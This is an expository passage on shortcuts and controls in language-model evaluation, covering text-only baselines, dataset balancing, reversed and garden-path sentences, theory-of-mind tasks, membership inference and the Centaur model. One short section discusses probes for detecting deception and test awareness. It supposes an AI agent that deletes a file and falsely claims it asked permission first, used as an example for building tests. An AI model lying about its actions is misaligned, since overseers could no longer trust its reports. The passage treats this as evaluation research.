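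The CLIP model in the table is fairly small. Hsieh and colleagues tested larger ones, but even the best CLIP score is below the captioning model's in every row except replaced objects and replaced attributes. In those two rows, a good score is still evidence that a model uses the picture. In the other five, it is evidence only if it beats a high text-only score.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether language models other than the one used for filtering could exploit shortcuts in SugarCrepe. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used as a filter averaged 52.7%. Two models from the same family, trained on different tasks, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5, a larger language model, reached 79.5%. Text-only systems also matched or beat CLIP's average on two other benchmarks, scoring 65.4% against 64.0% on VALSE and 79.2% against 71.6% on VL-Checklist.

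They recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, and scoring images and captions in groups. Winoground does this with 400 hand-made examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words. Each caption is right for one image. As with pair accuracy for reversals, a system that can't see the images and always picks the same caption never gets both images right, however odd the other caption is. A similar problem arises with images when designers use image generators to make the wrong ones, because models can often tell generated images from photographs.

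### How far balancing can go

Filtering a test against one model after another can't prove that it is free of shortcuts, because any baseline can fail while a shortcut remains. Feng and colleagues added code words to SNLI that gave away every label, but a baseline that saw only one of the two sentences couldn't use them.

Evaluators also can't test for every possible shortcut. Feng and colleagues observe that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solved the task. They cite SWAG, whose designers had chosen wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers, but BERT, a stronger model that saw the whole input, solved it easily.

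A more general approach is to say in advance which features must carry no information. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the answer. If $Y$ is the set of possible labels, then every label $y$ should be equally likely given any word $x_i$:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

A test of whether a machine understands film reviews has to include enough reviews like "the amazing thing is that anyone paid for this" to make the word *amazing* useless on its own. This may seem too strict, since *amazing* is a good sign that the writer liked the film, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical classifier should use it.

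People who write test items rarely achieve such a balance, and collecting more items doesn't help. Suppose a collector starts from a balanced pool of reviews and discards each negative one that contains *amazing* with probability $r$. All the positive reviews with the word remain, but only a share $1-r$ of the negative ones. The share of positives among reviews with the word is then

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

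With $r = 0.1$ this is 52.6%, however many reviews the collector gathers. What changes is how easy the bias is to detect. With two labels, a share $\hat{p}$ measured over $n$ occurrences differs from 50% by

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

standard errors. For a share of 52.6%, that is about 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues ran the corresponding three-label test on SNLI, with a threshold strict enough for some 28,000 different words (about five standard errors). Many more words failed than earlier work had found, including *for* and *to*, which slightly favour the neutral label, and *there* and *near*, which favour entailment.

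Models had picked up these weak clues too. The researchers gave single words as input to an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak.

Combinations of words can still predict the label after single words have been balanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can get all four right by memorising the phrases, but it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

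If pairs of words are balanced as well, by adding texts in which "very good" is negative and "not good" is positive, no model can learn the task from the four phrases, because they no longer give any information about what the words mean. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that there is nothing left to learn if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common with every label.

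They also doubt that designers should remove all such regularities. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. Readers need these defaults because most texts leave much unsaid, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn them.

This is a stronger objection to balancing training data than to balancing a test. In a test made of reversal pairs, each bag of words appears equally often with each answer, but every item still has a right answer because word order determines it. Designers only have to balance the features that the shortcut uses, which requires a clear idea of the ability they want to measure. They can use a separate test to measure whether a model knows that people like gifts, which a balanced test won't reveal.

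A clue that remains in a test may not affect the result. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests whether models that receive the whole item rely on clues in part of it, a question Srikanth and Rudinger had raised the year before. It alters items and checks how the answers change. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies a similar idea to models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. The researchers move one clue and leave the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the clue. They also measure accuracy, because a model that depends on a clue can do worse when the clue moves, even if its answer doesn't follow the clue to its new place.

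### Answer options and memorised items

Language models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, a shortcut that can draw on word order, grammar and a good deal of reasoning. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this, and the models could sometimes infer the missing question from the options.

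A bag-of-words baseline may miss this shortcut entirely, because using the shortcut means comparing the options and working out what the question might have been. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason before answering are especially good at it. But the fact that a model can use a shortcut doesn't necessarily explain its normal score. In *From Small to Large* (2026), rebuilding the question did not explain the medical exam scores.

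Designers can prevent this shortcut as they do with captions, by writing two questions that have the same options but different right answers. A model given only the options can't distinguish the two questions.

This control doesn't rule out memorisation. A model whose training data included a public benchmark may recall the answer to each exact question, which requires the words in their original order. If it has memorised 40% of the reversal pairs and guesses on the rest, it will get the same item and pair accuracy as a model that understands 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. To distinguish the two, an evaluator needs items that the model can't have seen. A program can produce these by filling templates with new words, but a model trained on the same templates may have learned which label goes with each, as BERT apparently did with the passives in HANS.

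## When failing a control does not show that an ability is missing

A model can also fail a control although it has the ability. Suppose a model reads "the bone chewed the dog" and answers that the dog did the chewing. An evaluator might argue as follows:

1. A model that can work out who did what would score at least *t* on reversed sentences like this one.
2. The model scored reliably below *t*.
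3. So the model can't work out who did what.

The first step assumes that nothing else about the reversed sentences lowers the score, which is often false. A reader might understand what a sentence says, decide that the writer made a mistake, and answer based on what the writer seems to have meant. The sentence might also be too long to remember, or the answer key might be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or to lack it. A model without the ability fails the control 95% of the time, but a model with it also fails 60% of the time because the sentences are odd. A failure then only lowers the evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability from 50% to 39%. If better sentences cut the 60% failure rate to 5%, the same failure lowers that confidence to 5%.

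### Sentences that readers take for slips

Psychologists have a theory of when a reader should suspect a slip. On the *noisy-channel* view, the sentence that reaches a reader may be a damaged copy of the one the writer intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* lists speech errors, background conversations and lapses of attention among the sources of damage. The reader therefore weighs up the sentences that the writer might have intended:

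$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{heard}) \propto P(\text{heard} \mid \text{intended})\,P(\text{intended}).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the intended sentence would arrive in the form the reader sees. The second is the probability that someone would intend that sentence.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. The writer may have meant that the mother gave the candle *to* the daughter. The literal reading doesn't assume that the writer made a mistake, but *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) points out that this is only a slight advantage, because people often leave out short words.

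To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the writer intended the believable sentence with probability 0.999 and the literal one with probability 0.001, and that writers drop *to* once in 100 times. The two readings then have the weights

$$0.999 \times 0.01 = 0.00999 \quad\text{(slip)}, \qquad 0.001 \times 0.99 = 0.00099 \quad\text{(literal)}.$$

The slip is about ten times as likely, so its probability is 91%. A careful reader should answer that the daughter received something, but a literal answer key would mark that answer wrong.

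Other reversals depend on less likely slips. The table uses the same odds for what the writer intended, and assumes that writers add a word one time in 1,000 and that two slips are independent.

| Sentence | Slip that would explain it | Chance of the slip | Probability that it was a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | *to* dropped | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | *to* added | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
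| The ball kicked the girl. | *was* and *by* dropped | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

The answer also depends on how often the reader expects writers to mean something absurd. If one writer in 20 means the absurd version, the probability of a slip in the first sentence falls from 91% to 16%, even though the reader's grammar is the same.

### What people do

*Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) summarises experiments that Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi published in 2013. People read reversed sentences and answered questions such as whether the daughter received something or someone. They read the sentences literally 93.4% of the time when it took two edits to make them believable, as with "the ball kicked the girl", and 56.1% of the time when it took one. For one-edit sentences, the figure was 46.0% when a word seemed to be missing and 66.1% when there seemed to be an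 extra one, the order the theory predicts.

The researchers then changed the surrounding sentences. When they put errors into half of the 60 filler sentences, literal readings of the one-edit sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. When they instead raised the share of implausible sentences from 12.5% to about 31%, literal readings rose to 72.6%. The participants presumably knew English equally well throughout, so the difference reflects what they expected of the writer. A language model that gets each item in a separate prompt cannot learn that implausible sentences are common in the test.

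*What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) describes a rival account, the *good-enough* theory, in which people often analyse a sentence only as far as their purpose requires and otherwise rely on world knowledge and the usual order of words. They can read in detail when they have to, for example when proofreading. A noisy-channel reader has worked out the literal meaning and rejected it, while a good-enough reader may never have worked it out. Both readers are able to work it out, so neither account supports inferring a missing ability from a wrong answer.

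People don't reinterpret every implausible sentence as a plausible one, though. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) reports five experiments in German, where the form of *the* can mark the subject and object, so either can come first. Participants rarely misread absurd sentences in the usual order, such as "the lettuce watered the gardener", or absurd passives. They misread absurd sentences more often when the object came first. In the first experiment, they answered 99.2% of questions correctly for normal sentences and roughly 26 percentage points fewer for absurd ones with the object first. Swapping two forms of *the* would have made those sentences plausible and also given them the more common word order.

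In the last experiment, Bader and Meng asked participants to correct the absurd sentences, and the participants often swapped the nouns. They could evidently think of that repair, but they seldom assumed it when they were only answering questions. So a model that interprets "the bone chewed the dog" as a mistake is readier to assume an error than most people are.

### What language models do

ChatGPT showed much the same pattern as people on the candle sentences. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested the December 2022 version on twenty such items, 1,000 times each. It read 3% of plausible sentences and 74% of implausible ones non-literally. Among the implausible sentences, the rate was 92% for those like "gave the candle the daughter" and 56% for those like "gave the daughter to the candle". A model that relied only on plausibility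 would have treated both kinds of sentence alike, so ChatGPT's mistakes are evidence that it was sensitive to grammar.

Vicuna, a smaller open model, gave non-literal answers for 50% of the implausible sentences and 37% of the plausible ones. It often failed even on plausible sentences, which had no apparent mistake to correct, so correcting apparent mistakes can't be the main explanation.

An evaluator can't assume that models rely on plausibility as people do. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used 40 Turkish sentences with two possible readings, one more plausible than the other. In one sentence, either a fashion model or her bodyguard could have run away from reporters. Plausibility strongly affected which readings 86 people chose. In three language models, the largest with 30.5 billion parameters, the effect was weak, unstable or reversed. Some of this difference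 may come from the method, because the people answered questions, while Karakaş compared the probabilities that the models gave to two continuations.

#### Separating plausibility from memory

Asami and Sugawara built a dataset called GELP to separate several reasons for misreading a sentence. GPT-3.5 wrote 80 believable sentences for each of eight constructions, and the researchers swapped a living and a non-living noun in each to make an implausible version. Every sentence has a true and a false hypothesis. It also comes in three lengths, alone or with one or two unrelated clauses, to vary the load on memory. That makes

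$$8 \times 80 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 7{,}680$$

items. Crossing plausibility with the right answer is useful because different strategies fail in different places. The table shows how three kinds of reader would answer.

| Sentence and question | Literal reader | Reader who follows plausibility | Reader who says yes if the words match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy kicked the ball. Did the boy kick the ball? | right | right | right |
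| The boy kicked the ball. Did the ball kick the boy? | right | right | wrong |
| The ball kicked the boy. Did the ball kick the boy? | right | wrong | right |
| The ball kicked the boy. Did the boy kick the ball? | right | wrong | wrong |

Asami and Sugawara collected answers from 304 English speakers, who saw each question only after the sentence had disappeared. Plausibility made little difference, with 87.9% of answers correct on plausible items and 85.4% on implausible ones. Length mattered more, as accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.9% when clauses were added. People were right 96.7% of the time when the answer was yes and 76.5% when it was no, so their errors look more like the last column than the one before it. An evaluator who used only long, implausible sentences could easily have blamed implausibility for errors caused by length.

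The researchers tested only versions of BERT that they had trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. The best model in their main set answered nearly all the "yes" items correctly. On the "no" items, it scored 83.3% for active sentences with two nouns, 43.5% for passives and 7.0% for sentences with three nouns, such as those about giving. People scored 66.0% on the three-noun items. A reader who relied on plausibility would get the plausible half of the "no" items right and average 50%, so BERT's 7.0% suggests that it was matching words.

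When Asami and Sugawara added 800 training examples like the difficult ones, BERT's agreement with people's answers rose from 74.3% to 84.3%. This suggests that the original failure came at least partly from the training data rather than from a limit on what BERT could learn. However, the new examples closely resembled the test, and a model also scores higher on agreement when it makes the same mistakes as people.

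#### Garden-path sentences

A *garden-path sentence* misleads the reader partway through. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted, but it is the subject of *ran*. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models whether the man hunted the deer, and counted "no" as correct. For comparison, they put the clauses in a clear order ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), replaced the deer with an unlikely target, or used a verb like *washed*, which can mean "washed himself" when it has no object. The figures are percentages of correct answers by people and by Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model.

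| Sentence | People, misleading order | People, clear order | Gemma, misleading order | Gemma, clear order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hunted, the deer | 13.3 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| hunted, the child | 48.0 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 |
| washed, the dog | 30.4 | 63.7 | 20.3 | 46.2 |

People scored only 19.8% on the deer sentences even in the clear order, which has no garden path. They probably inferred, reasonably, that a man who was hunting while a deer ran away was hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", which participants could not choose. Low scores in the first row are therefore weak evidence of bad grammar in people or models. The last row is a better test because "no" is clearly the correct answer, and the misleading order lowered accuracy by 33 points for people and 26 for Gemma.

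People answered easy questions about the same sentences, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, with 95.4% accuracy. Without that check, their average of 37.0% on the difficult questions might have looked like carelessness. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

Amouyal and colleagues also had models split each sentence into two. On sentences in the clear order, almost all the models they scored separated the man's hunting from the deer's running more than 90% of the time. A model can therefore answer that the man hunted the deer and still divide the sentence correctly. A correct split isn't strong evidence of understanding, since a model could cut the sentence at *while*. But every model was less accurate on the misleading order, so the garden path did cause errors of its own.

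In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same researchers tested 31 models on four kinds of garden path and three other difficult structures. GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures when its reasoning effort was set to low. Setting the effort to high raised its scores on the four kinds of garden path by 29 to 55 points, to an average of about 88%. An evaluator who tested only the low setting might have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't analyse such sentences.

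More reasoning made several small models worse, including the smallest Qwen model, which lost 28 to 51 points on the garden-path sentences.

#### Adding a second task

People rely more on plausibility when they have other things to think about. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether models do too. It put sums between the words of long GELP sentences, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In the dual task, a model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. In the noisy single task, it got the same text but had to ignore the sums. The plain single task had no sums.

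The noisy single task is needed because jumbled text could make a model rely on plausibility without any extra work. To isolate the effect of the work, Emura and Sugawara calculated

$$D = (A_{\text{plausible}} - A_{\text{implausible}})_{\text{dual}} - (A_{\text{plausible}} - A_{\text{implausible}})_{\text{noisy}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A positive $D$ means that solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences.

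GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed such a widening in most constructions, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100% throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did worse on implausible sentences when the sums appeared, whether or not they had to solve them. People in Gibson's experiments similarly read less literally when other sentences contained errors.

Emura and Sugawara attribute the widening to limited cognitive resources, but the wording of the prompts may also have caused it. The dual-task prompt told the models to prioritize the quality of the sums over that of the answer about the sentence, while the noisy prompt told them to ignore the sums. Following the dual-task instruction might by itself have made the answers about the sentence worse. Either way, these models had already understood the same constructions without the sums, so their extra errors don't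 show that they lacked the grammar.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer from the sentence as written, even if it describes something impossible. If the model then succeeds, it had the ability but wasn't using it. The instruction could create a new shortcut, because a model might pick the less plausible answer every time. The test should therefore include normal sentences, which such a model would get wrong. Worked examples can also show the model that it should answer literally. The prompts in the dual-task study included an example in which a refrigerator painted a carpenter, along with the literal answer.

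Instructions help less when the evaluator compares the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences. *Shades of Zero* (2025) told its human participants to take every sentence strictly literally, but notes that there is no obvious way to make a model's probabilities reflect a literal reading, since training text is full of non-literal language.

Plausible reversals, such as "the guide showed the king the prisoner" and "the guide showed the prisoner the king", give a reader little reason to suspect a mistake in the text. But evaluators still need absurd sentences to test whether a model will follow a text that contradicts what it would otherwise predict.

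A human comparison group shows how hard the items are for readers who certainly know the language, but only if people and models are tested under matching conditions, which seldom happens. In the garden-path studies, people saw one word every half second and had five seconds to answer, while models received the whole text and several worked examples. The human scores therefore don't measure how well people could do with the sentence in front of them and more time. Good comparison data also require many participants. The follow-up study showed each participant only one test sentence, to prevent practice effects, and needed 5,380 responses.

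Results from a small group may be inconclusive. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people for the dual task and kept 14 after screening. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 points in the dual task and 3.5 in the noisy one, so $D$, the difference between these gaps, was 2.9 points. The difference was in the expected direction, but they did not test it statistically because the group was so small.

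An evaluator should check that the model can do the plain version of the task. If it fails on ordinary sentences with the same construction, as Vicuna often did, its failure on absurd ones is weak evidence of how it handles absurdity. Emura and Sugawara required at least 80% accuracy in the plain single task for each construction, separately for plausible and implausible sentences. This requirement excluded sentences like "the mother gave the candle the daughter" for every model.

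Such a strict screen can remove the most informative cases. People misread those sentences more than most others, and a model that did the same would fail the screen even if it could handle the construction. Screening only on plausible sentences would avoid this, but a model could then pass by choosing the more plausible reading. Pairs like the king and the prisoner make a better screen.

### When only the literal reading will do

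A critic can object that this excuses a real fault. If an unusual lease requires the landlord to pay the tenant a deposit, and a model answers that the tenant must pay the landlord, the model has failed at the task. Its answer misinforms the tenant even though it describes the more common arrangement.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with leases should test it on unusual leases, with the instructions it will have in practice, and count an error whenever it substitutes a more usual meaning for what the lease says. The result describes what the model does under those conditions. To conclude that the model can't read the lease correctly, the evaluator would also have to try telling it to read literally and giving it more time to reason. The distinction matters because a better prompt may fix a model that can read literally but doesn't. A model that lacks the ability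 will need more training or a replacement.

The noisy-channel account makes predictions that can fail, so a suspected slip by the writer cannot excuse every wrong answer. A model that corrects slips should do so less often when the correction needs more edits, when absurd sentences are common in the prompt, and when the evaluator has told it that the text is accurate. GPT-4o's errors in the dual task fit the first prediction poorly. It often misread passives such as "the bartender was blended by the cocktail", even though the writer would have had to add two words by mistake. Emura and Sugawara suggest that under load it relied on the order of the main words (*bartender*, *blend*, *cocktail*) and neglected the small words that reverse their roles.

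## How controls changed four disputed claims about language models

### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks. In one, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". To answer correctly that this person expects chocolate, a reader has to keep the person's belief separate from the facts.

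In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave theory-of-mind tasks to several models. Models published before 2022 almost always failed. But davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2022, got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

Kosinski first checked whether the words in the stories could explain the models' answers. A model might answer "chocolate" just because that word is more common than "popcorn", so Kosinski also reversed the stories, putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". This early version of the paper also tested stories with their words scrambled. If a model had still given the expected answers, the words alone would have been enough to produce them.

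Neither check can detect whether a model is using the rule "people believe what the label says". The rule still gives the right answer when the two foods are swapped. Scrambling hides which word was on the label, so a model that followed the rule would fail on scrambled stories, just as a model with theory of mind would.

In 2023, Ullman published altered stories for which this rule gives the wrong answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. In many of Ullman's examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original task but did not recognise that the belief had changed.

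These failures fit the label rule, but they don't show how often the model followed it. Ullman picked two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and wrote eight true-belief scenarios that davinci-003 failed, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). The model might also have failed for another reason, such as not inferring that someone who looks at a transparent bag knows what is in it, which would be a gap in its knowledge of seeing rather than of beliefs. An evaluator could check this by adding a sentence saying that the person sees the popcorn. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) examines why models fail these alterations. Shapira and colleagues (2024) tested models more widely, on six tasks, and found some ability, but it was far from robust.

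Kosinski built true-belief controls into every task in the final version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks has one false-belief scenario, three closely matched true-belief scenarios, and a reversed version of all four. A model answers two prompts about each scenario, and Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all 16 answers were right. This rule extends pair accuracy from two items to sixteen. A model that always followed the label would fail every task that included a transparent bag.

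With this scoring, davinci-003 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT each solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski equates GPT-4's score with that of a six-year-old. davinci-003, which had previously scored at the level of a nine-year-old, was now well below the level of a six-year-old.

Part of the drop comes simply from requiring so many right answers. If a model gets each prompt right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it solves a share

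$$p^{16}$$

of the tasks. A model that answered 90% of prompts correctly would solve about 19% of tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%. Errors probably cluster in particular tasks, in which case davinci-003 got fewer than 90% of the prompts right. Still, its 20% doesn't mean that it was usually wrong. Guessing between two answers would solve about one task in 65,000.

The comparison with children is loose because the children's results come from past studies, as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out. If those studies scored each story separately, the comparison is unfair to the models, which had to get eight scenarios right at once.

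The controls also do not exclude a more elaborate rule. A model could answer with the contents of the bag if the story says that the person has seen them, and with the label otherwise. This rule would solve the popcorn tasks. It's debatable whether it is a shortcut, since what people have seen determines much of what they believe. To distinguish it from a broader ability, evaluators need stories in which beliefs arise in other ways. *CogToM* (2026) includes some, such as stories about what one character thinks another believes and stories in which a false belief leads to a misunderstanding.

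Results for GPT-4 in 2023 are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Running Kosinski's original tasks on those models wouldn't be conclusive either. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised them, but the tasks have been online for years, and newer models may have trained on them.

### Detecting training data and reading internal activity

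Attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data had looked successful on tests such as WikiMIA. But Das and colleagues, and Meeus and colleagues in *SoK*, found that bag-of-words classifiers could also tell the training texts from the others, because the two groups differed in date or wording.

The difference in dates also undermines the false-positive rate of 5% reported for the best attack on WikiMIA. The dataset has no old pages that were missing from the training data, so it can't measure how often an attack wrongly flags one. An attack that only recognised old text could flag just 5% of the non-members in WikiMIA, which are all recent, but nearly every old text that a model had never seen. A publisher who used such an attack to try to prove that a company had trained on a book from 2010 would probably get a positive result whether or not the company had.

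Researchers can remove this clue by splitting one collection at random, training a model on one part and withholding the other. A classifier that uses only the texts will then, on average, identify 5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. With 1,000 members, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so an attack that identified 8% would be clearly above chance. This method only works with a model whose developers have disclosed which texts they trained it on and which they withheld.

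A similar doubt applies to probes meant to detect deception in a model's internal activity. Suppose researchers train a probe on honest and deceptive transcripts, and the deceptive ones mention money more often. The model's internal activity reflects the topic of a text, so the probe could score well by detecting talk of money. Similarly, a probe for test awareness could rely on formatting differences between exam questions and real users' requests.

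A text-only classifier trained on the same transcripts as a probe shows how well clues in the text predict the label. A probe for high-stakes conversations clearly beat such a classifier. If the classifier had done as well, the probe might still have been detecting something real, but there would have been no reason to look inside the model to find it.

Designers could also use reversal pairs in tests of deception. Suppose an AI agent asks for permission and then deletes a file in one log, but deletes the file and then asks in another. In both cases the agent reports that it asked first. The two transcripts contain the same words, but only the second report is a lie, so a bag-of-words baseline scores 50%.

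### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Psychologists usually build a separate mathematical model for each kind of experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced a single language model, Centaur, that could be used in place of many of them. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. A typical transcript gives the instructions and then, for each trial, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened. Centaur predicts each choice from the text before it.

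The researchers measured Centaur's accuracy by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. On participants outside the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for the psychologists' specialised models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

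However, people tend to repeat their choices, so someone who has pressed J nine times in a row will often press it again, whatever the task. Since the transcripts include earlier choices, a model could take a shortcut and predict many later ones from these alone.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the effects of the task information and the earlier choices separately. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when they withheld the task but kept the earlier choices. In other tasks, it underperformed when they removed the earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

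Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the trials.
- They deleted everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever the surrounding text.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the choices, and on all four when given no instructions or misleading ones. Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. But it predicted significantly better with the original text than under any of the three changes, so it was using some of the information those changes removed.

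The test with misleading instructions is weaker than it looks. Liu and Ding argue that a model that followed the instructions would always answer J, but Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. Since the transcript shows participants pressing other keys, a good predictor should conclude that they are ignoring the instructions. Deleting the instructions is also a mild change, because the trials reveal much of the task. In one experiment, each trial describes a tree's leaves and branches, whether the participant planted it, and the points won. Most readers could work out the aim from a few such trials.

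The comparison with specialised models also doesn't show what share of Centaur's accuracy depends on past choices. Centaur, given only past choices, may beat a specialised model because that model makes poor use of them.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured that share directly, though not on Centaur itself. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed information from the prompts step by step. If an experiment offers $k$ possible responses, a model that gives each the same probability scores $\ln k$. The share of the model's advantage over this guesser that survives a change is

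$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's score. With two options, $\ln k$ is 0.69. A model that went from 0.50 to 0.60 would keep about half its advantage.

The table gives the averages for eight models on 27 experiments.

| Prompt | What remains | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | Trials, with outcomes and choices | 0.84 |
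| Masked content | Choices, in sentences with fillers such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choices only | Choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. Hiding what participants saw and what happened to them eliminated nearly all of it. The models were therefore using more than past choices, since otherwise masking the rest would have made no difference. The masked prompts also kept the layout of each trial, so the models weren't just using the layout to find the choices.

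A model can always score zero by giving every option the same probability, so the negative scores mean that the altered prompts misled the models. The models had trained only on complete transcripts, and sentences full of fillers were unfamiliar input. As with scrambled text, part of the drop in score may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from missing information.

For the same reason, the last row doesn't show how well a system could predict people from their past choices alone. Measuring that would require training a model on only those choices, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI hypotheses. That model would be a fair partial-input baseline for Centaur, and it might score well above zero.

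The averages also hide differences between experiments. Xie and Zhu's finding holds up on the two sequential tasks that Oh and Gobet also examined. So a model may rely heavily on habit in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and both critics and defenders can find examples to support their view.

Oh and Gobet then tested whether their models used the order of trials sensibly. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out of three objects. The sets of three were independent of each other, so rearranging the earlier trials should not affect the next prediction, and in the fine-tuned models it barely did. In the other experiment, participants chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Rearranging these trials changed the predictions, which is good evidence that the models picked up the link between answers and offers,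 or at least noticed when it was broken. The first result is weaker evidence, since a model that ignored the earlier trials would also produce it.

The original Centaur paper by Binz and colleagues included a test that makes the shortcut harder to use. Centaur played through whole experiments by itself, so the earlier choices in the transcript were its own and it had no participant's habits to copy. In a game with two options of unknown value, it scored an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Similar averages are a looser standard than correct predictions of single choices, but a model that only repeated its earlier choices would be unlikely to meet it.

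New experiments are a harder test. In the original paper, Centaur did better than both Llama and a specialised model on a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, and on a three-option game whose closest training examples had two options. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a specialised model beat Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, people have to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Centaur kept using the old rule much more than people do, as one would expect of a model that relies too heavily on past choices.

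The results for Centaur were more favourable in a larger collection of experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour on new tasks better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This shows that something Centaur learned carries over to new tasks, but it could be the habit shortcut, because people repeat themselves in new experiments too.

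Oh and Gobet's smaller models generalized less well. All 14 of the models they trained beat the best untrained one on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend such models for the limited purpose of estimating how predictable people's choices are in experiments like those in the training data, so that psychologists can see how much a theory leaves unexplained. Exploiting people's habits as a shortcut doesn't make a model worse for this purpose, because habits are part of what makes people predictable, but it matters when someone claims that the model explains how people think.

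### Meaning without familiar words

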